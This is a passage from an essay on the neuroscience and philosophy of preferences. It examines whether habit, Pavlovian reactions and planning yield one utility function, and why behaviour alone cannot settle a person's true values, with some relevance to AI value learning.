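Drives on their own are better evidence for a single utility function than for the composite claim. Juechems and Summerfield contrast their account with the common currency, because their account keeps each need on a separate dimension and lets the greatest need dominate the choice. But the distance from the set points is still a single number, so food and water can be compared on one scale.

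### Chicks that chased their food away

Some actions don't seem to depend on a comparison of outcomes. Psychologists distinguish three ways of selecting an action. Pavlovian control produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food or freezing at a threat, and extends them to signals that predict food or danger. Model-free control repeats whatever has brought reward in the past. Model-based control uses knowledge of how the world works to predict each action's outcome. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe Pavlovian responses as powerful but inflexible, whereas the other two can in principle learn any action that an animal can try out.

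Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry young chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. For 20 of the 40 chicks, a machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so they could eat only by walking away from the food. If a chick started 20 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm towards it, the cup ended up 30 cm away. If the chick walked 10 cm in the other direction instead, the cup ended up 10 cm away.

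Over 100 trials each, these chicks succeeded in 22% of trials when the visible surroundings moved with the cup, and in 35% when the cup moved alone. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so approaching it still worked. They succeeded in 94% and 99% of trials, respectively.

When only the cup moved, the chicks learned to reach it by walking to a piece of glittering tape that marked where it would meet them. As they got better at this, they began to turn round too early and lunge at the cup, which sent it away again, and they lost the skill. One chick in the harder condition succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials by stepping sideways with its head up, apparently to avoid looking at the food.

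Hershberger proposed that a chick acts to make the cup loom larger in its view, and that its legs automatically do what normally has that effect. He did not describe the behaviour as Pavlovian. That interpretation comes from *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006), which treats running towards food as a built-in response that can defeat learning.

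An older experiment with pigeons is better evidence for their reading. Pigeons peck at a light that signals food, even when the food will come anyway. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams cancelled the food whenever a pigeon pecked. The pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, so they lost food they could have had by doing nothing.

Dayan and colleagues model this as a contest between a preference learned from reward and a Pavlovian pull towards pecking. Holding back brings one portion of food and pecking brings none, so the learned preference favours holding back by 1. The Pavlovian pull equals the average amount of food the pigeon has learned to expect when the light comes on. If the pull has a weight of two thirds, the learned preference has a weight of one third, and the pigeon holds back half the time, then it expects half a portion. The weighted pull is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the weighted preference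 for holding back is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two balance, so the pigeon goes on pecking half the time. If it held back more often, it would get more food, come to expect more, and feel a stronger pull towards pecking.

An observer who treated every peck as a revealed preference would conclude that the pigeon sometimes prefers pecking to eating. Dayan and colleagues think that both processes are directed at getting the food, but that the Pavlovian one has very few actions available, mainly approach and withdrawal. On their view, the pigeon has one goal and pursues it poorly, which is a problem for the mechanistic reading but not evidence of a second utility function.

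They suggest that some human lapses have the same cause. A reaction that moves people towards whatever is in reach will look short-sighted, as when the smell of a bakery interrupts a walk to work. In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described dogs that ran round a fence to reach food if released far from it, but if released close by ran straight at the food and failed to get it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie objects that conditioning governs what people expect, not what they do. On this view, the smell might make a bun seem more attractive, but the person would still choose it in the ordinary way. That is plausible for buns but fits the pigeons badly, since a bird that only expected food would have no reason to peck when pecking cancels the food.

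### Looking for habits in people

A model-free habit depends on how well an action has worked before, not on what it will bring now. Researchers can therefore detect one with a devaluation test, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the researchers then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that plans will press less after this, while a rat acting from habit will keep pressing, as rats with long training did in some experiments.

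In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Afterward, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but those with three days of training kept pressing.

Other laboratories could not repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training. Two further groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of extra training on the snack task. But many of their participants kept pressing after only one day of training, and both groups concluded that the task produces habits very quickly.

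Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may collect food for later, and someone who stops eating early may just want to finish the session. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and turned one outcome into a loss. Of the 107 students they analysed, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that had become a loss. Extra training did not make students less sensitive to the change and, if anything, made them more sensitive. Of the 52 students with more training, 40 adjusted strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 with less.

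Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the spoiled outcome as more pleasant, and exploratory analyses suggested that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier datasets and again found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so some of the behaviour could still have been real habit. But they show that a person who fails this test may be pursuing a goal the experimenter thought was gone.

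Changing the test doesn't solve the problem. In the degraded contingency test, researchers change the rules so that pressing the key prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

Habits show up when people have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick and others in which participants gave an old, practised response when forced to answer quickly, but the right one when they had longer to prepare. This suggests that habits persist in people but planning usually suppresses them, so a devaluation test without time pressure would be a poor way to detect them.

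### Planning and habit in the same choice

The two-step task measures habit and planning together. In Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 17 people each played about 200 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols, called left and right here. Left led to one pair of new symbols (the blue pair) 70% of the time and to another (the pink pair) 30% of the time, and these odds were reversed for right. The player then picked a symbol from that pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so players always had something to learn.

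The informative rounds are those in which a player chooses left, unexpectedly lands on pink and wins. Habit makes the player more likely to choose left again, because left was followed by a win. Planning makes the player more likely to choose right, because pink now looks better and right usually leads there.

Suppose the planner estimates that the best blue symbol wins 60% of the time and the best pink one 40%. Left is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and right is worth 0.46. If the win raises the estimate for pink to 70%, left is worth 0.63 and right 0.67, so the planner switches to right.

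Daw and colleagues found signs of both planning and learning from past reward. Players tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but this depended on whether they had reached the win by the usual route. In the best-fitting model, the value of each first choice was a weighted average of a planned value and one learned from past reward. For the median player, the weight was 39% on planning and 61% on past reward.

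Many researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum to model-free learning, because it follows the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. In these brain scans, the activity reflected expectations based partly on planning, more so in the players who planned more. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner. Planning might, for example, help to train habits that could later run without it.

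The estimated share of habit may also be too high. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people fuller instructions and found that their choices then showed little or no simple model-free influence. The related article *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that players who misunderstand how the symbols lead to the pairs will plan from that misunderstanding, and their choices can then look like a mixture of planning and habit. Like the snack experiments, this work makes human behaviour look more goal-directed than it first seemed.

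Even if the original figures are right, planning and habit both served the same goal, money. They gave left and right different values because planning used knowledge of the routes and habit did not. The model averages the two values, so it still ends with one number for each option.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's work comes closer to showing two kinds of value. Berridge separates wanting something, or being drawn to get it, from liking it when it arrives. Rats show liking through facial expressions, such as licking their lips at a sweet taste. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, still make these expressions when researchers put sugar in their mouths, but they will not go and get food.

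Wanting can also change before liking does. The LessWrong post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge on well-nourished rats. The rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water, which they hated, and they kept away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went to it eagerly. A stored record of past rewards could not have produced this, since every past experience of the salt had been bad. The new bodily need must have changed the value of the signal directly, as we would expect from the set-point account if the brain knew what the lever signalled.

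Choices reveal wanting more directly than liking. If a smoker craves cigarettes far more than they enjoy them, a utility function that fits the smoker's purchases will rank cigarettes above things that give more pleasure. A utility function in Bentham's sense, which measures pleasure, would rank cigarettes below those things. Both wanting and pleasure have some claim to be called value.

In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan proposes that liking is an immediate but provisional estimate of how much good something will do in the long run, which the brain can later cancel. On this account, the pleasant taste of saccharin is an early estimate that turns out to be wrong. Liking would then be an input to a single valuation rather than a separate goal. It is harder to see how this would resolve the smoker's conflict, which can last for decades.

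### Whether emotion is a separate process

The best-known experiment on emotion and reason suggests that they cooperate. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid large rewards but lost money overall. Healthy players learned to avoid them, and their skin began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to the vmPFC did not sweat beforehand and kept drawing from the bad decks. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings steer people's choices before they understand the reasons.

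In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with more careful questions. They found that players generally knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. The sweating may therefore accompany knowledge rather than replace it. This removes the main reason for thinking that feelings acted alone, though they may still have an influence.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as states that arise when people get, lose or fail to get something they would work to obtain or avoid. Relief comes when a punishment ends or does not happen. On this view, emotion is part of goal-directed action and well-learned habits involve little of it, which is why a driver can follow a familiar route without feeling much about each turn.

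Rolls also criticizes the use of freezing and other conditioned reactions as a model of human emotion. Damage to the amygdala can weaken such reactions while leaving most of people's emotional behaviour and feelings almost unchanged. If that is right, we can learn little about anger or grief from the Pavlovian reactions of chicks and pigeons. Rolls thinks reasoning, however, can give people goals that their emotional systems do not have, so the stronger sense of the composite claim is more plausible for reasoning than for habits or reactions.

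Pool's group reported that people with more anxiety and worry were more likely to keep pressing for the spoiled snack. This finding about stress seemed to link feelings and control more directly, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not find the association when they looked for it with their improved test.

### Ten dollars today or twelve tomorrow

People most often feel of two minds when a present reward conflicts with a future one. Someone may choose $10 today over $12 tomorrow, yet prefer $12 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days. After 30 days, the same person would want to take the $10 instead.

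In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published the imaging study behind the idea, mentioned in the last section, that an impatient system in the brain competes with a more patient one. They found that some areas responded to immediate rewards, while parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay.

A simple version of the two-system idea gives 70% of the weight to a patient system that values every dollar in full and 30% to an impatient one that values only money available today. The $10 today is worth 7 + 3 = 10, while the $12 tomorrow is worth 8.4, all from the patient system. If both payments are moved a month later, the impatient system gives neither any value, so the $12 is worth more, at 8.4 to 7.

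A single system can do the same if it uses hyperbolic discounting, for example by valuing a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + 0.25 × the delay in days).

| | $10 today | $12 tomorrow | $10 in 30 days | $12 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems | 10 | 8.4 | 7 | 8.4 |
| One hyperbolic value | 10 | 9.6 | 1.18 | 1.37 |

Both rows produce the change of mind, so the change of mind can't show how many systems there are.

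The brain scans were ambiguous too. Stronger activity when immediate money was on offer could come from areas that respond only to immediate rewards. It could also come from a single value signal, because people discount delayed money and so often value immediate sums more. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the two explanations by keeping the immediate sum fixed and varying the delayed one. Activity in the areas in question tracked how much each person valued the delayed sum, so those areas were not responding only to immediate rewards.

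This is good evidence against an impatient system located in those areas, but weaker evidence that a single process makes the choice. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) describes a model by Frost and McNaughton in which one system computes subjective value, while separate systems represent the options, retrieve memories, compare the values and control movement. Two people with identical valuation systems could choose differently because one of them remembers overdrawing an account last month.

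Researchers also haven't settled which brain area does what. The review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012) found no agreement on what each region contributes to such choices. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) cited evidence from people and animals that weighing the options and selecting one are both widely distributed in the brain.

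Dayan and colleagues suggest that a Pavlovian reaction to a bun within reach could look like impatience even if the person does not value the future any less, a possibility that neither side's scans address. They accept that this cannot be the whole explanation, because people also discount future rewards steeply in abstract tasks, where there is nothing in front of them to approach.

### Vetoing the cake or valuing it less

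On Thursday the customer put the cake back. Reflection may have made the cake less appealing, or it may have stopped the customer from taking the cake even though it was still as appealing. Both are forms of reflective override, but they have different consequences for a utility function.

In a 2009 study, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel asked people on a diet to rate foods separately for taste and health, then decide in a scanner whether they would eat each food or a neutral alternative. Some participants regularly turned down tasty but unhealthy foods, and others rarely did. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC followed how much the person wanted each food. It reflected both taste and health in those with self-control, but only taste in the others.

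The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe further to the side, was more active when people exercised self-control. Its activity was also linked to the vmPFC's in a way that suggested it was adjusting the value signal. The introduction to a later imaging experiment, *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* (2015), cites this kind of result in support of a single system that combines both aspects of a food. On that view, self-control changes what goes into the value and does not need a separate system to override it.

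Making the cake tastier can undo one kind of override but not the other. Suppose the cake scores 4 for taste and −3 for health, and an apple scores 2 for each. With no weight on health, the cake wins by 4 to 2. With a weight of one half, the cake is worth 2.5 and the apple 3, so the customer takes the apple. If a better recipe raises the cake's taste score to 6, its value rises to 4.5, and a customer who only reweighted health would choose it, while one who had ruled out cake would still refuse it, however good it tasted.

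Hare, Camerer and Rangel's results fit reweighting better than a veto, which would have left the value signal high for foods that people refused. But the study mostly compared different people, and those who refused unhealthy foods may have cared more about health and so had little to override. The scanner also measures slow changes in blood flow, so it cannot easily show whether a food's value fell before the person decided or as a result of the decision.

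Vetoes may also be more common outside the laboratory than in it. A vegetarian may refuse a burger because it doesn't appeal to them, or may refuse it even though it smells wonderful. Only the second refusal is a veto, and a list of what the person ate would not distinguish the two. The difference doesn't matter for the representational reading, because we can rank every forbidden dish last in either case, but it matters for the mechanistic reading, because in a veto the value the brain computed for the burger did not determine the choice.

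### What settles a conflict

In Dayan and colleagues' model, which of several processes controls behaviour depends on the weight given to the Pavlovian pull. Evolution may have set this weight high because approaching food usually works. They suggest that experience might adjust it, and that what people call the will could be effortful planning suppressing a simpler response. They contrast this with a proposal by Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, in which a deliberative system can overcome an emotional one, but this takes effort and so happens only when it seems worthwhile.

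In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a version of the two-step task to test whether people can learn when planning is useful. They concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between model-based and model-free control. The forced-response experiments also suggest that circumstances affect this balance, since limiting the time people have to respond is enough to bring back an old habit.

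Researchers disagree about whether the brain needs a common scale to settle these conflicts. Sripada thinks the brain assigns a value to each system as a source of advice. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* considers it unlikely that a single currency arbitrates between the systems, though it allows that some of them may use one internally. Habits could win over planning because they are faster, without the brain ever comparing the value of the two.

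Whether a utility function exists depends less on the answer than on how stable the balance between planning and habit is. Suppose planning assigns a value of 3 to the salad and 1 to the sandwich, while habit assigns 1 to the salad and 4 to the sandwich.

| Weight on planning | Salad | Sandwich | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4 | 1.9 | Salad |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | Sandwich |

If the weight always stays at 70%, the weighted averages are themselves a utility function. The composite claim would still be true of the brain, because two processes contributed to the averages, but one function would fit every choice. If the weight falls to 50% whenever the customer is in a hurry, no function over the dishes alone will fit all the choices.

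A utility function over dishes and circumstances could still represent the customer's choices if it treated "salad in a hurry" as a separate option, just as it could include hunger. But hunger changes what a meal does for the customer, whereas a lack of time doesn't have to change anything about either dish. If the function ranks the sandwich higher when the customer is in a hurry, the ranking reflects which process was in control, not a greater liking for sandwiches.

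## Which of a person's conflicting preferences are their own

A smoker resolves every morning to quit and smokes every evening after dinner. Anyone who watched for a month could predict the next cigarette. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a smoker like this to show that a model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what the person values. If a utility function is supposed to represent what the smoker wants, and not just what they do, somebody has to decide whether the resolution or the craving counts as what they want.

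### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want their desire to stay healthy to determine what they do.

Frankfurt compared two addicts who take the same drug equally often. One hates the addiction and struggles against it, while the other is glad to have it and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Their choices are the same, but on Frankfurt's view the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it doesn't to the unwilling one.

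Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the craving counts as the smoker's own only if the smoker wants to have it, then the wish to quit should have to pass the same test. It might fail, for instance if the smoker wishes they worried less about their health. Stopping at the second level seems arbitrary, but applying the test at every level leads to an endless series of desires.

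Frankfurt later compared the smoker to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop after a few checks if they are confident that more would give the same answer. In the same way, a smoker who wholeheartedly wants to quit has no reason to ask whether they want to want to quit. This is a good answer for people who have made up their minds, but it doesn't help those who are still torn, whose preferences are the hardest to identify.

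Watson held that people's values are their judgements about what is good, which differ in kind from cravings. This ends the regress of higher desires, because a judgement rests on reasons rather than on another desire. It also assumes that people's reflective judgements are more truly their own than their cravings are.

### A utility function hidden in the planner

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led an AI safety institute, suggested that neuroscience might help separate a person's values from their other motives. The suggestion relies on the division between Pavlovian, model-free and model-based control. If someone poisons the cheese that a rat gets by pressing a lever, habit (model-free control) may keep the rat pressing when planning (model-based control) would make it stop, but it would be odd to conclude that the rat wants the poisoned cheese.

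Muehlhauser thought that people might likewise disown their habits and built-in reactions on reflection, and accept only the planning system's preferences as their values. A person could then have a usable utility function that the two simpler systems normally hide. He added that nobody yet knew whether the planning system contains anything so coherent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes had prompted the search, but he was suspicious of such a convenient answer. Keeping only the coherent part would make the problem far easier, but love and friendship might be in the other two systems.

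This worry is serious because planning needs a goal. Someone who plans a visit to a friend in hospital uses knowledge of bus routes and visiting hours, but none of that knowledge makes the visit worthwhile. If affection for the friend comes from a built-in reaction or an attachment learned through past rewards, removing those systems could leave the planner with no reason to go. Muehlhauser's suggestion works for the poisoned cheese because the habit and the planner are both directed at getting food, and only the planner takes into account that the food has changed. The suggestion is much riskier when the systems have different goals.

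The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has raised a doubt about reflection. Ordinary desires come from many sources, including hunger, sex and laziness. Byrnes suggests that desires about desires come mostly from one source, the drive for social status, which would explain why they seem simpler and more coherent. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which someone enjoys the thought of studying Swahili but dislikes studying it, and so keeps intending to study and never does. The smoker may likewise enjoy being someone who is about to quit.

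If Byrnes is right, the wish to quit has no special authority just because it is reflective. But his view is a hunch rather than an experimental result, and a desire can persist without the motive that first produced it. Byrnes describes how social drives can lead someone to value integrity, and that person may then want to act with integrity even when nobody would find out. If the smoker would still want to quit while living alone on an island, it matters less that the wish began with other people's opinions.

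On reflection, people don't always favour planning either. In the same online discussion, another participant guessed that many people would prefer to be more spontaneous and instinctive. Someone who plans every hour of a holiday may wish they didn't.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

Economists who advise on policy usually judge whether people are better off by what those people would choose, so conflicting choices are a practical problem for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for such cases. The rule defines what is better for a person by their choices rather than by any objectives behind them, so economists can apply it without deciding which desire is real.

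The rule separates the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or the order of a list. These conditions may affect what people choose, but the economist treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person chooses the first under some conditions and the second under others, the rule leaves the two unranked.

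Suppose the canteen customer ranks four dishes differently under three conditions:

| Condition | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Plenty of time | Soup, salad, sandwich, cake |
| In a hurry | Sandwich, soup, cake, salad |
| Cake on display beside the till | Cake, sandwich, soup, salad |

Four dishes make six pairs, and the rule would rank all six if the customer always had plenty of time. Adding the hurried choices leaves only three rankings, which put soup above salad, soup above cake, and sandwich above cake. Adding the display leaves only soup above salad. Under the rule, soup, sandwich and cake are then all acceptable choices from the full menu, and only salad is a mistake, though the customer has resolved to eat more of it.

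The same thing happens with prices. If a student would pay at most $56 for a keyboard after seeing a high number and at most $16 after seeing a low one, the rule ranks the keyboard above $10 and below $60 but does not rank it against $30.

The gaps can become very large when choices extend over time. Bernheim and Rangel apply the rule to a standard model of impatience. In a simple version, a person values any later reward at 95% of what it would be worth today, however long the delay. In a single choice made today, they will wait for a later reward that is more than about 5% better.

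A series of daily offers can produce a very different choice. Suppose a reward worth 100 will arrive in ten days. On day 9, the person would accept slightly more than 95 instead of waiting. On day 8, they foresee this, so they expect waiting to bring them about 95 the next day. That is worth about 90 to them on day 8, so they would accept slightly more than 90. The same reasoning, repeated for each earlier day, leads them to accept about 60 today, although they could have had 100 by waiting. Their choice between 60 today and 100 in ten days therefore depends on how the offers arrive, and the rule cannot rank the two.

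A reward 10 days away must be about 1.7 times as good as a reward today to rank above it. The later reward must be about 4.7 times as good if it is 30 days away and 135 million times as good if it is a year away. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may therefore help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

The strict rankings from Bernheim and Rangel's rule never form a circle. The rule also never ranks an option a person chose below another they could have had, as long as the choice is among those that count. Because it never overrules these choices, the rule leaves some pairs of options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. When conflicts between choices are small, the rule's results are close to those of ordinary utility theory.

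### Deciding which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel would fill some of the gaps by leaving out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic because they look the wrong way, which doesn't mean they prefer being hit by a car. Evidence from the brain can help identify such mistakes. If someone chose badly from a written list, and a scan shows damage to the areas that process vision, we have a reason to trust the choice they made when they heard the list read aloud.

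Bernheim and Rangel treat addiction in the same way. They argue that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that predicts rewards from cues, so choices made when those cues are present rest on faulty information. If this applies to the smoker, lighting a cigarette at the sight of an ashtray would not count, but a decision made that morning would. The argument depends on the cue producing a false forecast, not just a strong desire. It gets some support from evidence that people can crave things far more than they enjoy them.

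Leaving out some of a person's choices is harder to justify when the person hasn't misunderstood anything. A smoker might decide in the morning to quit, then smoke that evening. Some people trust the morning decision because it was made away from temptation. Others could reply that the smoker fully appreciates what they would be giving up only in the evening, with the cigarette in hand. Bernheim and Rangel think the pattern of choices alone cannot settle which decision to trust.

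Asking the smoker which of the two choices should count doesn't settle it either. The smoker would have to answer before the evening, and so would again be choosing at a distance, which is hardly a neutral way to decide whether distance helps. We could ask for a further choice about whether to trust that answer, and so on without end. Watson found a similar regress in Frankfurt's theory, with desires in place of choices.

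### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification".

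Some behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would prefer without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Its proponents use psychology to explain the errors, but they don't explain what mental process would produce consistent preferences if the errors were gone.

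They illustrate this with Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, unlimited powers of reasoning and all the relevant information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would improve his health, but these facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

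Removing Joe's errors may therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display. If we required a rational person to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could invent one, but it would be arbitrary and we would have no reason to attribute it to Joe.

Real experiments raise the same difficulty. In one that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The wording of the offer is a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much, so something is wrong with the pair of answers, but we can't tell from this which one is too high or too low.

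Leonard Savage changed his mind about the Allais gambles by asking himself a third question, whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million, and using the answer to settle the two original choices. Infante and colleagues accept this as a sensible way to make up one's mind, but they see no reason to think that it uncovered a preference Savage already had, since a different series of questions might have led him to different choices.

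The objection does not apply to every mistake. If two companies sell identical electricity and someone picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely infer that they would rather pay less. The objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's approach than Infante and colleagues suggest when they describe the two approaches as similar. If Joe's choices still conflict after the economist excludes those based on misunderstandings, Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves cake and fruit unranked.

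Hausman disputed the charge that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends a more modest goal, arguing that welfare can depend on informed preferences despite the objection about inner agents. For example, we can correct a smoker's false belief that light cigarettes are harmless without knowing what a perfect reasoner would want.

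Infante and colleagues would allow economists to tidy up inconsistent preferences for practical purposes. A doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can fit a utility function to them and use it to choose a treatment, much as a statistician studying unemployment might pick one of a person's two addresses as their home. Neither has to claim that they have discovered a hidden truth. (Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people.)

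### The same behaviour with opposite wants

Purification requires us to work out from someone's behaviour both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal both.

One model of a person has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and lapses, and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

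Suppose the smoker buys nicotine patches every morning and smokes every evening. The table gives three explanations of this behavior. In each, not buying patches and not smoking both have a reward of 0.

| Planner | Reward for buying patches | Reward for smoking | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
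| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buys patches and smokes, whatever the rewards |

Three accounts of a smoker's preferences predict exactly the same behaviour. In the first, the smoker wants both nicotine patches and cigarettes. In the second, the smoker wants to avoid both but always does the opposite of what they want. In the third, the smoker has no preferences.

Most people would give a fourth explanation, that the smoker wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings in the evening. It fits the behavior equally well, but so does the reverse, that the smoker wants to be ill and buys patches because their planner has the opposite faults.

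Any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. An adviser who knew what a smoker would do in every possible situation still couldn't tell from that alone whether to hide the cigarettes or hand them over.

The potential loss from a mistake is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the adviser does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour. In a single choice between smoking and not smoking, the safest policy for an adviser who knows nothing about the rewards is to toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to half the worst possible.

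This problem is deeper than the one in the supermarket, where two shopping trips fitted several utility functions. More purchases at other prices would have narrowed those possibilities, because the economist assumed that the shopper was maximizing something. Without an assumption about the planner, more data doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person's life, but the best action for that person is different in each. If a method uses only the record, its chances of picking the right action in each world add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the record is.

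### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle doesn't rule out the anti-rational smoker, even though that theory seems contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything the smoker would do is a million characters long. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying the explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour. If an explanation took only half a million characters, adding a short instruction to run it would give a program for the behaviour well under a million characters long, which is impossible.

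The three explanations in the table are almost as short as possible. To build the first, take the program for the behaviour, add a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action it produces and 0 to anything else, and add another line telling the planner to take the action with the highest reward. The second needs two extra minus signs, and the third needs no rewards at all. (The first is the same trick that made everyone a utility maximizer by giving a utility of 1 to whatever they did.)

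The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to include the smoker's behaviour and also which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For the students who saw an arbitrary number before pricing a keyboard, it would have to include how far the number moved each student's price. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) write in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a person's rewards and planner together contain more information than their behaviour.

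Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular judgement adds something that isn't in the behaviour. But the case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be only two minus signs longer, so we could not use simplicity to decide whether the smoker wants to be healthy or ill.

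One possible solution is to choose a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such languages exist, but we would need to know the right explanation to design one. Considering a program's running time doesn't help either, since the artificial explanations run about as fast as the behaviour program.

### Looking inside the poker player

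Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether looking inside someone's head would help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice has to decide whether to call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the hand).

Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Either of two aims, which are opposites in this hand, could explain her call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

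If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might be able to tell. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. This is a reason to think that evidence from the brain can add something choices cannot, as supporters of the mechanistic reading have hoped.

But it works only if we know what each step represents, such as the chance of winning. Neuroscientists usually identify a signal by matching it with what a person or animal does, as they did with the monkeys' choices between juices. In doing so, they assume that the choices show what the animal wants.

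We could also watch how a human Alice bets when she already knows Bob's cards. If she bets to win, most people would conclude that she wants the money. They would be assuming that she isn't anti-rational, which seems obvious but doesn't follow from anything she does.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

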